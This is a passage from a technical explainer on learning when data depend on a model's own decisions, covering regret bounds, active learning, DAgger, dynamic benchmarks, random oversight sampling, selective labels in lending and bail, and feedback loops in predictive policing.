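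A cruder method is to restart the learner at intervals, discarding everything it has learned. Let V be the total change in the loss functions over all T rounds, and let B be the number of rounds between restarts. Ignoring constants, relearning adds √B of extra loss per block, or T/√B in all, and using outdated data within blocks adds about B·V. These two amounts are equal when B = (T/V)^(2/3), and the total extra loss is then of order T^(2/3)·V^(1/3). With T = 10,000 and V = 10, a block should last about 100 rounds. If V were four times as large, a block should last about 40 rounds.

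*An Equivalence Between Static and Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2024) proves that no algorithm can achieve a bound based on the sum of squared steps, instead of path length, for every comparator sequence. Such a bound would be lower for a target that takes many tiny steps, because squaring makes tiny steps count for very little.

These bounds apply to a learner that can change its model freely, but replacing a model in use costs money and can disrupt other systems. Patel (2026), in *When Is Tracking Affordable?*, limits the learner's total movement and has the target jump back and forth between two extremes. Even though the learner knows the target's whole path in advance, its regret grows in proportion to T if the limit is below some constant fraction of the path length. In Patel's simulations, the path length was √T, and one learner could move at most a quarter of that distance. As T rose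 from 250 to 8,000, its regret stayed at about half the maximum possible, while the regret of an unrestricted learner fell from 6.0% to 1.1% of the maximum. A company that can afford to retrain only rarely may fall behind a change that it predicted correctly.

### Testing on each case before training on it

The online protocol also provides a way to evaluate a learner, because each case tests the current model before the learner trains on it. No model is scored on a case it has already seen. The running average of the losses on these tests, which Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi calls "sequential risk" in his foreword to Orabona's book, measures the whole learning procedure rather than any one model it produces. Cursor follows the same order with Tab, since each checkpoint handles new requests before Cursor trains on them.

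This test-then-train score remains meaningful when the distribution drifts. Given everything that happened before round t, the loss on case t is an unbiased estimate of the model's risk at that moment. The errors of these estimates average out, by a version of Hoeffding's inequality for sequences that depend on their own past. After 10,000 rounds with losses between 0 and 1, the chance that the models' average risk exceeds the score by more than 0.025 is at most 5%.

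The score is less useful for choosing settings. With a fixed dataset, an analyst can compare several learning rates on held-out data and keep the best, but Orabona points out that an online learner gets only one pass through its stream. Running all the candidates side by side, as with the ten step sizes, avoids the problem as long as the candidates do not affect the stream. A good score on one stream also doesn't show that an algorithm will work on others. Orabona's example is Adam, a popular training algorithm. Researchers found by mathematical analysis that it fails on certain sequences of losses.

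### What regret leaves out

Regret compares the learner with alternatives on the sequence that actually occurred. If the learner's predictions helped produce that sequence, an alternative might have faced a different one. In the bridge example, a 20-minute forecast attracts so many drivers that the crossing takes 30 minutes. Suppose that a 30-minute forecast keeps enough drivers away that the crossing takes 20, and that drivers go by the previous day's forecast. A service that forecasts 20 minutes every day is then wrong by ten minutes every day. On the recorded crossing times, a constant forecast of 30 would have been perfect, so the service's regret is ten minutes a day. But if it had forecast 30 every day, the crossings would have taken 20 minutes and it would still have been wrong by ten.

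Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, make this precise by letting the loss in round t depend on all the learner's actions so far, fₜ(a₁, …, aₜ). An action here is whatever the learner puts out in a round, such as a forecast. Standard regret against a fixed action a replaces only the latest action:

E Σ [ fₜ(A₁, …, Aₜ) − fₜ(A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, a) ].

The second term describes an impossible situation, in which the world responds to the learner's real history while the learner secretly plays something else. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds no natural interpretation for standard regret when the opponent adapts. Policy regret replaces the entire history, so it compares the learner with what would have happened had it played a from the start:

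E Σ [ fₜ(A₁, …, Aₜ) − fₜ(a, …, a) ],

for the action a with the lowest total loss. (Performative regret applies a similar idea to models that change their own data distribution.) The bridge service has high regret and almost no policy regret. The reverse can happen too. Suppose one action makes every option cost 1 in the next round. A learner that repeats this action has almost no regret, because all the alternatives look equally bad. Arora and colleagues remark that it is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

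They also prove that no learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent. For any learner, let y be an action it chooses in the first round with probability p above zero. The opponent assigns every action a loss of 0 in the first round. In every later round, it assigns every action a loss of 1 if the learner began with y, and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), while playing any other action throughout would have given a loss of 0, so policy regret grows in proportion to T. For example, a learner that picks between two actions with a fair coin has an expected loss of about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. Standard regret does not reveal this failure, because all actions have the same loss in each round and the regret is therefore zero.

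The proof needs an opponent who never forgets the first move. If losses depend only on the current action and the previous m, Arora and colleagues show that the learner can do well by holding each action for a batch of τ rounds and updating once, on the batch's average loss. Only the first m rounds of a batch still reflect earlier actions. After that, the losses show how the world responds when the learner keeps to that action. If the underlying algorithm has regret at most R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret of the batched version is at most

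τ·R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ, for τ greater than m.

With longer batches, fewer rounds have losses that depend on the previous batch's action, but the algorithm updates less often. For a standard algorithm that observes only the loss of the action it took, the best batch length gives policy regret of order T^(2/3) over T rounds, compared with √T for its ordinary regret. With two actions, 10,000 rounds, an opponent who remembers one round, and batches of ten, the policy regret bound is about 1,995, or 0.20 a round. The same algorithm's ordinary regret bound is about 312, or 0.03 a round.

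A penalty for switching actions is one example of such short memory, because it depends only on the current action and the previous one. Drivers who adjust to a new forecast within a few days are another, so a navigation service could keep each forecasting rule in place for longer than that before judging it. A customer who leaves after one bad recommendation is more like the opponent in the impossibility proof, because no later recommendation will bring the customer back.

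## What changes when the learner chooses its data?

An online learner takes cases as they come, but in active learning the learner picks which of many unlabelled cases a person should label. This saves money where labels cost more than data. Recordings for a speech recogniser are cheap, for example, but someone has to mark where each speech sound begins and ends, as Dasgupta points out in *Two faces of active learning*. The learner's current model determines which cases it picks, so active learning gives up the fixed-sample assumption by design.

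### Ten labels instead of a thousand

The standard example is a threshold on a line. Every case to the left of some unknown point is negative, every case to the right is positive, and every label is correct. Suppose the learner must reach an error of at most 0.001.

If the learner picks cases to label at random, it learns only that the threshold lies between the rightmost negative case and the leftmost positive one. In a sample of n cases, the gap between two neighbours contains about 1/n of the distribution, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000 labels to locate the threshold to within about 0.1% of the distribution.

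An active learner can draw 1,000 unlabelled cases, sort them and ask for the label of the middle one. If that case is positive, the threshold lies to its left, and the learner can ignore everything to its right. Each answer halves the number of remaining cases, so about ten labels are enough. In general, random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε labels for an error of ε, and binary search needs about log₂(1/ε). *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) calls this an exponential speedup. The learner needs fewer labels but still has to collect the 1,000 cases.

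### Richer models and noisy labels

The saving can disappear if the positive cases form an interval with two unknown ends. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* divides the line into 1/ε slots of probability ε and supposes that at most one slot is positive. A negative label rules out only one slot, so for ε = 0.001 the learner has to try about 500 slots for an even chance of finding the positive one. But if the interval covers 10% of the distribution, the learner needs only about ten random labels to find a positive case and two binary searches of about ten labels each to locate the ends.

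*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) lets the learner request labels and also cases that all the models still under consideration get wrong. When the models are intervals, requests for such cases can be exponentially more powerful than requests for labels, because a person can point directly to a rare positive case.

Noisy labels are a more common obstacle. One wrong label makes a binary search discard the half that contains the threshold. To guard against this, the learner has to ask for many labels near the boundary, where people are often least sure of the answer.

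Let η be the lowest error rate of any model in the set, and let d be the set's VC dimension, a measure of its richness. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) proves that in the worst case an active learner needs on the order of dη²/ε² labels to get within ε of η, compared with dη/ε² for random sampling. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, active learning needs 100d labels and random sampling needs 1,000d. But halving ε quadruples the number of labels the active learner needs, whereas in the noise-free threshold problem it adds only one.

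For years theorists could prove a saving of this kind only for some sets of models. In 2025 Hanneke proved it for every set, at least for the leading term of the label count, in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) cites older results that active learning cannot in general do much better than random sampling under arbitrary noise. Hanneke's result is compatible with these because the saving is a factor of roughly 1/η, which is large only if some model in the set is accurate. For a particular problem with a set H of |H| models, the algorithm in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) uses at most on the order of log |H| times the minimum number of labels, and improving on that factor is NP-hard in general.

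### How a learner gets stuck

Many practical strategies fit a model to a few random labels and then keep asking about the case closest to the model's boundary. Dasgupta shows how this can fail, using four groups of cases on a line. From left to right, they are:

- 45% of cases, all negative
- 5%, all positive
- 5%, with the left half negative and the right half positive
- 45%, all positive

If the learner starts with five random labels, there is a 59% chance that all of them come from the two large groups. Suppose the learner then places its threshold in the mixed group. From then on it queries only cases in that group, and its threshold converges to the group's midpoint. This threshold misclassifies the entire small all-positive group, for an error of 5%. A threshold just to the left of that group would have an error of only 2.5%. More labels do not help, because the learner is confident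 in its predictions for the misclassified group and never queries it.

One remedy is to keep every threshold that the labels have not ruled out and ask for the label of any case on which these thresholds disagree. In the example, the remaining thresholds range from one large group to the other, so they disagree about the neglected group and the learner asks for labels there. If labels are noisy, the learner keeps every threshold whose error on the data so far is within a margin of the lowest.

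### Importance weighting

Another remedy gives every case some chance of being labelled. When case t arrives, the learner computes a probability pₜ from the case's features and the earlier data, and requests the label with that probability. Let Qₜ be 1 if it requests the label and 0 if it doesn't. Importance weighting counts each labelled case 1/pₜ times. If a model θ has loss ℓ on the case, then

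E[ (Qₜ/pₜ)·ℓ ] = pₜ·(1/pₜ)·ℓ + (1 − pₜ)·0 = ℓ,

E[ (1/T)·Σ (Qₜ/pₜ)·loss(θ; xₜ, yₜ) ] = R(θ).

The first line averages over the random decision to request a label, and the second also averages over cases drawn from D. The weighted average is therefore an unbiased estimate of the risk, however unevenly the learner samples. The derivation requires that pₜ is never zero and that it does not depend on the unseen label. In *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data*, Rodemann and Bailie (2025) credit Horvitz and Thompson with proving in 1952 that such an estimator is unbiased.

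In the four-group example, suppose 10,000 cases arrive in the stated proportions. The learner labels all 500 cases in the mixed group and one in ten of the rest, for a total of about 1,450 labels. These include about 50 of the 500 neglected cases, and each of those labeled cases counts ten times, so the group has its full weight. The estimated error is then about 5% for the midpoint threshold, compared with 2.5% for the better threshold, so the learner picks the better one.

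This method increases the variance of the estimate. A case with loss ℓ and probability p of being labelled adds ℓ²·(1/p − 1), which becomes very large as p approaches zero. With p = 0.1, the 5% estimate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. If the learner labels only one in a hundred cases outside the mixed group, it needs about 595 labels, but the standard error rises to 2.2 points. In about 12% of attempts, it will then label two or fewer of the neglected cases and choose the wrong threshold.

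Beygelzimer and colleagues prove a general bound in which the margin of error is proportional to 1/p_min, where p_min is the lowest probability the learner uses. For 1,000 models, 10,000 cases, 95% confidence and p_min = 0.1, the margin is 0.46, which is too large to be useful for an error rate. Their algorithm avoids this by setting pₜ to the largest difference in loss that any two remaining candidates could have on the case. Weighted differences in loss then never exceed 1, and the learner needs only these differences to rank the candidates.

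In a test on 2,000 handwritten threes and fives, the algorithm used less than a third of the labels, and its test error was very similar to that of a learner trained on all of them. A simpler version, with decision trees and p_min = 0.1, saved fewer labels on some tasks. On a spam dataset, it used 44% of the labels and had an error of 9.0%, compared with 8.9% for a learner trained on all of them. On a yeast dataset, it used 82% and had an error of 28.8%, compared with 28.6%.

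*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) argues that the method suits a stream of cases better than a fixed pool, and questions the value of importance weights in deep learning. The weights may matter little in training, probably because a large network can fit every training case whatever its weight, but they remain useful for evaluating a finished model. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses a small model to choose which test cases are worth labelling for a larger one. This usually estimated the larger model's risk more accurately than random testing did, but it failed in one instance because many labels in the dataset were wrong.

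### What active learning saves in practice

*The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) compares active learning with two other ways to cope with scarce labels: data augmentation, which adds altered copies of labelled cases, and semi-supervised learning, which also trains on unlabelled ones. Active learning alone improved results by only 1–4% over random sampling, while the other two methods gained up to 60%. Active learning still helped when added to strong versions of the other methods, so the paper recommends it as a last step.

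For language models, even that small gain may disappear. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) studied online preference training, in which a model produces several answers to a prompt and learns from a judgment of which is better. Choosing prompts and answer pairs by their expected usefulness gave little or no benefit over choosing at random. The researchers suggest that the model's own answers are varied enough, and that it has already learned in pretraining much of what it could learn from the selected examples. They tested one selection strategy on two datasets, with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

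The blog post *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) describes a Google system in which a language model labels a large pool, a clustering program finds cases where the two classes overlap, and experts label only those. Google reported needing up to 10,000 times less training data with no loss of performance. But the experts' labels were also more reliable, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing the cases.

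In materials science, the goal is often to find the best candidate rather than to predict well on all of them. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reviews a system by Wang and colleagues in which a language model proposes the next experiment. On four datasets, the system usually found the best material after testing less than 30% of the pool. Testing in random order would take about half the pool on average, so the system saves fewer tests compared with random order than compared with testing every material.

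### Imitation learning and compounding errors

An active learner chooses which labels to request without altering the cases, whereas a program that drives a car alters them, since each turn of the wheel determines what the camera records next. In imitation learning, a program learns such a task by copying an expert. The simplest method records the states the expert encounters and the actions it takes, then trains a classifier to predict the action from the state.

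Suppose the classifier disagrees with the expert with probability ε at each step, measured on the expert's own states. A run lasts T steps.

1. Until its first mistake, the program visits the same states as the expert would. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε.
2. After that mistake, the program may be in a state that the expert never visited, such as the edge of the road. The training data do not cover such states, so in the worst case it errs at all T − t + 1 steps from t onwards.
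3. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most ε·(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε·T(T + 1)/2, which is of order T²ε.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, a program that met only familiar states would average one mistake per run. The bound allows 50.5. A program that never recovers from its first mistake averages about 37, fewer than the bound because many runs go a long time before the first mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which one mistake makes the following answers wrong until another mistake reverses the effect. The paper's formula for this example gives about 28.7 mistakes. A held-out test on the expert's states would show a 1% error rate in all these cases.

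Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects labels where the program actually goes:

1. The expert performs the task, and the first program trains on the recording.
2. The current program performs the task, and the software records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action that would have been right there.
4. The next program trains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats.

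If a program disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the states it reaches itself, its expected number of mistakes is Tε, or 1 in the example. Earlier mistakes add nothing further to this total, because ε already includes the states they led to.

But a mistake can add more than one point to the total cost. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To bound the program's total cost, Ross and colleagues start with the expert in control of every step and hand the steps to the program one at a time. Each handover adds at most u times the probability of a disagreement at that step, so the program's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. If the expert can correct any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant. With u = 5, the extra cost in the example is at most 5. If a mistake sends the car off a cliff, u can be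 as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

DAgger's guarantee comes from online learning. Retraining on all past data is the strategy known as "follow the leader", and each round's loss is the current program's loss on the states it reached. This strategy can fail with separate options because the learner may switch wildly between them. The guarantee therefore needs a strongly convex loss, for which the best fit shifts only a little with each new batch. Low regret means that the programs' average loss on their own states is close to the loss of the best single program on all the data, and at least one program must do as well as that average.

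The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, and the basic theorem assumes unlimited data in each round. ε is now the error of the best single program on all the states collected over the rounds. This error can exceed the original 1% if no program in the set can imitate the expert both on the road and at its edge.

In tests on two video games, a kart race and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods. Its main practical drawback is the amount of expert time it requires, much of which goes into labelling the mistakes of early programs. The expert can reduce this work by controlling some of the steps in the first rounds. Cursor's live training of Composer also collects data in situations that the current model reaches, but it relies on users' reactions and has no expert to supply the right action.

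### Dynamic benchmarks

Researchers can also let a model's failures determine what goes into a benchmark. *Dynabench* (2021) describes a platform where people try to write examples that fool the best current model. Researchers use these examples to test models and to train better ones, which people try to fool in the next round. In later rounds of ANLI, a dataset built this way, fewer than one in ten attempts fooled the model.

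*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) studies how far this process can go. In its model, each round produces a classifier with error at most ε on the current data. Annotators then find all the classifier's failures on the distribution of interest, D. The next round's data are an equal mixture of the original data and every set of failures so far. After the last round, the classifiers are combined by vote.

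Three rounds reduce the error from order ε to order ε². Suppose the original data come from D itself and a perfect classifier exists.

1. The first classifier errs on at most a fraction ε of D.
2. Its failures make up half of the second round's data. The second classifier therefore errs on at most 2ε of those failures, and the two classifiers share errors on at most 2ε² of D. The second errs on at most 2ε of D overall.
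3. Each earlier set of failures makes up a third of the third round's data. The third classifier errs on at most 3ε of either set, so it shares errors with the first on at most 3ε² of D and with the second on at most 6ε².
4. The majority is wrong only where at least two classifiers are wrong, which is at most 11ε² of D.

For ε = 1%, the majority vote errs on at most 0.11% of cases. But Shirali and colleagues also prove that, for sufficiently rich sets of models, there are distributions on which the error can stay at ε²/8 or more, no matter how many rounds follow or how the organisers weight the data and the votes. That lower bound is 0.00125% in the example, so later rounds might still reduce the error by a constant factor, but they cannot guarantee an error of a smaller order than ε². The obstacle is forgetting. As rounds accumulate, each old set of failures makes up a smaller share of the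 data, so a new classifier can fail on more of that set while keeping its total error below ε.

Noisy labels make the problem worse. If a fraction δ > ε of cases have random labels, every classifier fails on about half of those cases, and annotators keep adding these failures to the benchmark. For on the order of δ/ε rounds, a constant share of the data consists of cases that no model can learn.

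A more elaborate design runs the three-round process three times, starting each run with the failures of the previous runs' majority votes. This lowers the error to order ε³, but it takes nine rounds of model building.

Shirali and colleagues also simulated the simple design on CIFAR-10 and on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. In both cases the error levelled off above zero, even though a perfect classifier existed. These simulations reweighted existing examples and used small models, so they don't show how soon a benchmark with newly written examples would stall. But the theory's assumption that annotators find every failure is generous, so its negative results are more convincing than its positive ones.

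Scores from different rounds are also hard to compare because each round's test is harder. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of tests for robots and other AI systems that act in physical or simulated environments, predicts that benchmarks will keep adding new failures. It recommends saving a fixed snapshot of each version and setting explicit rules for retiring old tasks.

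### Labelling a random subset of live cases

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a way to collect data during use without the bias of active learning. The model answers every case as it arrives. Afterwards, a random draw that the model cannot predict selects a small fraction of the cases, and a person labels them or rates the answers. These cases become the next training data. Christiano calls this counterfactual oversight, because a person might have checked any of the answers.

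The draw is independent of both the case and the answer, so the labelled cases are a fair sample of the live cases from the same period, and their average loss is an unbiased estimate of the average over all of them. Every case has the same probability p of being drawn, so no importance weights are needed. If a fixed model handles a million cases, a person labels 10,000 of them and losses lie between 0 and 1, then with 95% confidence the true average is at most 0.012 above the estimate. The model also cannot behave well only on the training cases, because nothing distinguishes them from the rest when it answers. This requires the draw to be unpredictable, though Christiano doubts that ordinary systems need a cryptographic random number generator.

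A continual sample also tracks drift. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) notes that new threats and model updates keep changing the platform's content, which makes it harder to measure performance over time. Labels from this week's cases describe this week's content, but next week's content may differ.

The guarantee covers averages and gives little assurance about rare catastrophic errors. Suppose a model fails disastrously in one case in 100,000 and a person checks 1% of cases. A million cases will include about ten disasters, and the chance that the person checks none of them is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Even when the person checks one, the harm has already happened, because checking comes after the answer. An operator who needs to prevent such errors has to look for them before deployment or review answers before they take effect.

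Random selection does not remove the effects of the answers either. A random sample of trips records the congestion that a navigation service's forecasts caused, but not the traffic that other forecasts would have produced. An answer can also influence its own label, as when a programmer accepts a code suggestion or a user rates a flattering reply. A random sample of ratings then gives an unbiased estimate of the average rating, which may differ from the quality the operator cares about.

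The scheme also assumes that someone can find the right answer for any case drawn. This holds for photographs, which a person can label whatever the model predicted, but not for loan applications, because a lender can find out whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan.

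## What if decisions determine which outcomes are recorded?

Courts, like lenders, see only some outcomes. A court learns whether a defendant would miss the trial or commit another crime only if a judge releases that person. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, writing about bail in 2017, called this *The Selective Labels Problem*, because the outcomes on record exist only as a result of earlier decisions. Bail alone makes the problem widespread. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that over 60% of the US population lives where courts use risk scores in decisions about release before trial.

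This kind of feedback is one-sided. A lender that is too optimistic about some applicants approves them, sees them default and can correct its model. If it is too pessimistic, it rejects them and never learns whether they would have repaid. The same problem affects anyone who tests a new model on old records. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a microlending company whose loan officers had made all the past decisions. The repayment record showed who was right when the new model would have rejected a borrower the officers had approved, but there was no loan to check when the model would have approved someone they had rejected.

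### Why more records may not help

Suppose a lender believes that 40% of applicants under 25 would default, when the true figure is 5%, and so rejects them all. A million more loans will make its estimates for older borrowers more precise, but won't correct its estimate for applicants under 25, because none of those loans will go to them.

In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that retraining on such records can end as far as possible from the right model, even if predictions affect no one. In their example, every applicant would repay. Nine in ten have the feature x = −1, and the rest have x = 1. The model has one parameter, θ, between 0 and some maximum B. It estimates an applicant's probability of repaying as σ(θx), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The lender approves an applicant if θx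 is at least 0.

1. If the lender could see every outcome, the best model would be θ = 0, which gives everyone a 50% chance of repaying. A larger θ would improve the prediction for the minority and worsen it for the majority.
2. With any positive θ, the lender approves only applicants with x = 1, and all of them repay.
3. On those records a larger θ always fits better, so retraining picks θ = B.
4. The next round approves the same kind of applicant and picks B again.

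With B = 5, the model gives nine in ten applicants a 0.7% chance of repaying, though all of them would repay. Its average loss is 0.007 on the approved applicants and 4.5 on all applicants. With θ = 0, the average loss on all applicants would be 0.69. The model is artificially simple and cannot predict that everyone repays, so the example shows how bad the result can get but is little evidence of how bad it usually is.

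Missing outcomes can also hide unfairness. One common standard requires a lender to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that this share is always 100% in every group when measured only among approved applicants, so a lender that checks only its own borrowers will always pass.

### Patrols that follow recorded crime

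*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) is the founding mathematical analysis of such a loop. It built on an earlier simulation of PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other cities used to decide where to patrol. In that simulation, PredPol kept sending officers to the same Oakland neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved away from the true crime rates.

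The analysis reduces the problem to one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for recorded crimes in area B.

1. Each day the station draws a ball at random and puts it back. Red sends the officer to A, and black sends the officer to B.
2. The officer discovers a crime there with probability λ_A in area A or λ_B in area B.
3. After a discovery, the station adds one ball of that area's colour.
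4. The next day's draw uses the new contents of the urn.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols in A is random. It follows a Beta(r, b) distribution, where r and b are the initial numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The two Oakland areas with the most incidents had 609 and 379 on record. Starting from those numbers, the first area's share would settle at about 62%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, even though patrols should be split equally when crime rates are equal. A longer history makes the final share easier to predict but no closer to 50%.

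If the rates differ at all, the share of patrols sent to the area with more crime tends to 100%. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, for example, allocating patrols in proportion to crime would give B only 52% of them. When the urn holds equal numbers of each colour, B gains 11 balls for every 10 that A gains. B then gets more patrols, which widen its lead.

However, the urn can take extremely long to approach this limit. Along its average path from one ball of each colour, the number of black balls grows as the number of red balls to the power 1.1. Area B's black balls make up 90% of the urn only once area A has more than three billion red balls. Where crime rates are nearly equal, the initial records will matter much more in practice than the runaway effect.

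Calls from residents reduce the error because they come from both areas wherever the officer goes. For the two Oakland areas, estimated crime rates would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the first. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula sends about 59.9% of patrols there, compared with 100% if only discovered crimes count.

Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding some discoveries. After each discovery, the station draws a second ball and adds the new ball only if the two draws differ in colour. Suppose 90% of patrols go to A. A crime discovered in A then has a 10% chance of being recorded, and a crime discovered in B has a 90% chance. The chance of visiting an area and recording what the officer finds is 9% for both, so new records arrive in proportion to the crime rates. If those rates are equal, the correction discards 82% of discoveries. It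 also works only if each area has a real chance of being visited. According to the paper, PredPol's users send officers to the areas with the highest predicted crime, and this rule produces no discoveries elsewhere.

Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on PredPol in simulation. They generated crimes from estimates of drug use in Oakland and ran PredPol's algorithm 300 times, each for a simulated year, choosing each day's area at random in proportion to its predicted crime. With the correction, the patrol shares fluctuated around the right values, but without it they varied widely between runs and did not settle at those values. No police force tried either version. They also assumed that officers discover crime, and residents report it, at the true rate. They acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed, and warn that their solution might not work without this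 assumption.

### Two conditions for reweighting

The policing correction is a variant of importance weighting. The weight is again 1/p, where p is now the probability that a decision reveals the outcome. As in active learning, the method requires that p stay above some positive minimum and that, among cases with the same recorded features, selection not depend on the outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) states both conditions formally for selective labels.

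A hard threshold breaks the first condition. If a lender approves only the 600 of 1,000 applicants who score above a cutoff, p is 1 for those 600, so each counts once and weighting changes nothing. The other 400 have a p of 0 and no recorded outcomes to weight, so the sample still describes only the approved applicants.

Doubly robust estimation, which combines weighting with a model's guesses, does not solve this. It gives each applicant the label

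μ(x) + (o/p)·(y − μ(x)),

where μ(x) is a model's estimate of the repayment probability, o is 1 for an approved applicant and 0 for a rejected one, and y is the recorded outcome. For a rejected applicant only μ(x) remains, and the model behind that guess trained on approved applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues tried the method in a lending simulation, with the model's predicted repayment probability standing in for p, and repeated retraining diverged.

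Human judgment tends to break the second condition. Suppose 80% of self-employed applicants would repay, but loan officers approve only those with full order books, of whom 95% repay. If the model's only input is whether an applicant is self-employed, it learns from the records that 95% of self-employed applicants repay. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that hidden labels can thus make the relationship between features and outcomes appear to shift, although the population is the same.

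### Approving some applicants at random

A lottery satisfies both conditions. Suppose a lender has rejected 400 applicants. It picks 20 of them at random, or 5%, and approves them after all. If 8 of the 20 repay, its best estimate is that 40% of the group, or 160 people, would have repaid. The standard error is

400 · √(0.4 × 0.6 / 20) ≈ 44,

so a 95% interval runs from about 74 to 246. Halving the error would take about 80 approvals.

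This rough estimate is enough for some decisions. If the lender earns $200 on a repaid loan and loses $1,000 on a default, it needs a repayment rate of about 83% to break even. The upper end of the interval is about 62%, so rejecting the group as a whole was right. But if 50 of the 400 have some feature that makes them good borrowers, the sample will contain only two or three of them, too few to detect the pattern. The lender can learn more for its money by giving applicants just below the cutoff a higher chance of approval and weighting the results to correct for the unequal chances.

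In this example the lottery costs the lender $10,400, since 12 defaults lose $12,000 and 8 repaid loans earn $1,600. The twelve people who default also end up with a debt they could not repay and a damaged credit record, while later applicants get most of the benefit of what the lender learned. Not exploring also harms the applicants who would have repaid but never get a loan, and that harm does not appear in the lender's accounts. D'Amour makes the related point that defaults mainly hurt the lender, whereas wrongful rejections mainly hurt the applicant and nobody observes them.

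In other settings, exploration can harm people other than the decision-maker. If a judge released defendants by lottery, strangers could become victims of crimes that detention would have prevented. Without exploration, however, people who would have caused no harm lose their liberty. A hospital that tested patients at random would expose some of them to an invasive procedure they did not need. A small random sample is easy to justify for small loans, but very hard to justify when it means releasing defendants whom a judge considers dangerous.

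### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Where a lottery is unacceptable, differences between decision-makers can partly replace it. New York City assigns bail cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release more defendants than others. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) starts from an imaginary judge who releases nearly everyone. Because her cases are a random sample, the misconduct rate among the people she releases would be close to the rate for all defendants.

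No judge releases every defendant, so researchers extrapolate. Suppose that among judges who release 70% of defendants, 20% of those released commit misconduct, and among judges who release 85%, 23% do. Extending the line to a 100% release rate gives 26%. This estimate doesn't require a theory of how judges decide, but it depends on defendants being assigned to judges almost at random and on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judges.

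Arnold and colleagues used this approach to correct a risk model for its missing outcomes and to remove racial differences in its inputs. The conventional model had given Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same underlying risk of misconduct. The new model eliminated that gap and reduced the mean squared error by 12.1%, an improvement that the researchers attribute to the correction for missing outcomes.

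An organisation can also create the variation itself by randomly giving some decision-makers an AI tool and others none. D’Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that such a trial reveals the exact difference in errors between the two groups, although many outcomes remain unknown in both. Suppose unassisted loan officers approve 60% of applicants, and 5% of all applicants are approved and then default. With the tool, these figures are 65% and 6%. Per 100 applicants, assisted officers approve four more people who repay and one more who defaults. If rejecting someone who would repay counts the same as approving someone who defaults, assisted officers make three fewer mistakes.

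Random assignment puts the same share of good borrowers in each group, up to chance, so if one group has four more good borrowers approved, it also has four fewer rejected. The groups can therefore be compared without knowing how many rejected applicants would have repaid. This comparison assumes that each applicant's outcome depends only on whether they get the loan, not on who made the decision or what happened to other applicants.

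### Bounds on what nobody observed

If an AI system has never made live decisions, the records give only a range for the difference between its error rate and the officers'. Suppose that, out of 1,000 applicants, the system would approve 100 whom the officers rejected and would agree with the officers on the rest. It would make 100 more mistakes than the officers if all 100 would have defaulted, and 100 fewer if all would have repaid. Its error rate could therefore be anywhere from 10 percentage points higher than theirs to 10 points lower, and the records cannot narrow that range without further assumptions. The range depends on the share of applicants whom the officers rejected and the system would approve, so the difference can be calculated exactly if the system would approve only applicants whom the officers also approved.

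A range can still be enough to reject a bad system. Liu, Molinari and Velez show that for some algorithms in use, an analyst can construct an alternative that is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. They measure accuracy by the error rate and fairness by how equally the algorithm selects people from the two groups. They also warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be wrong, which matters because the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy.

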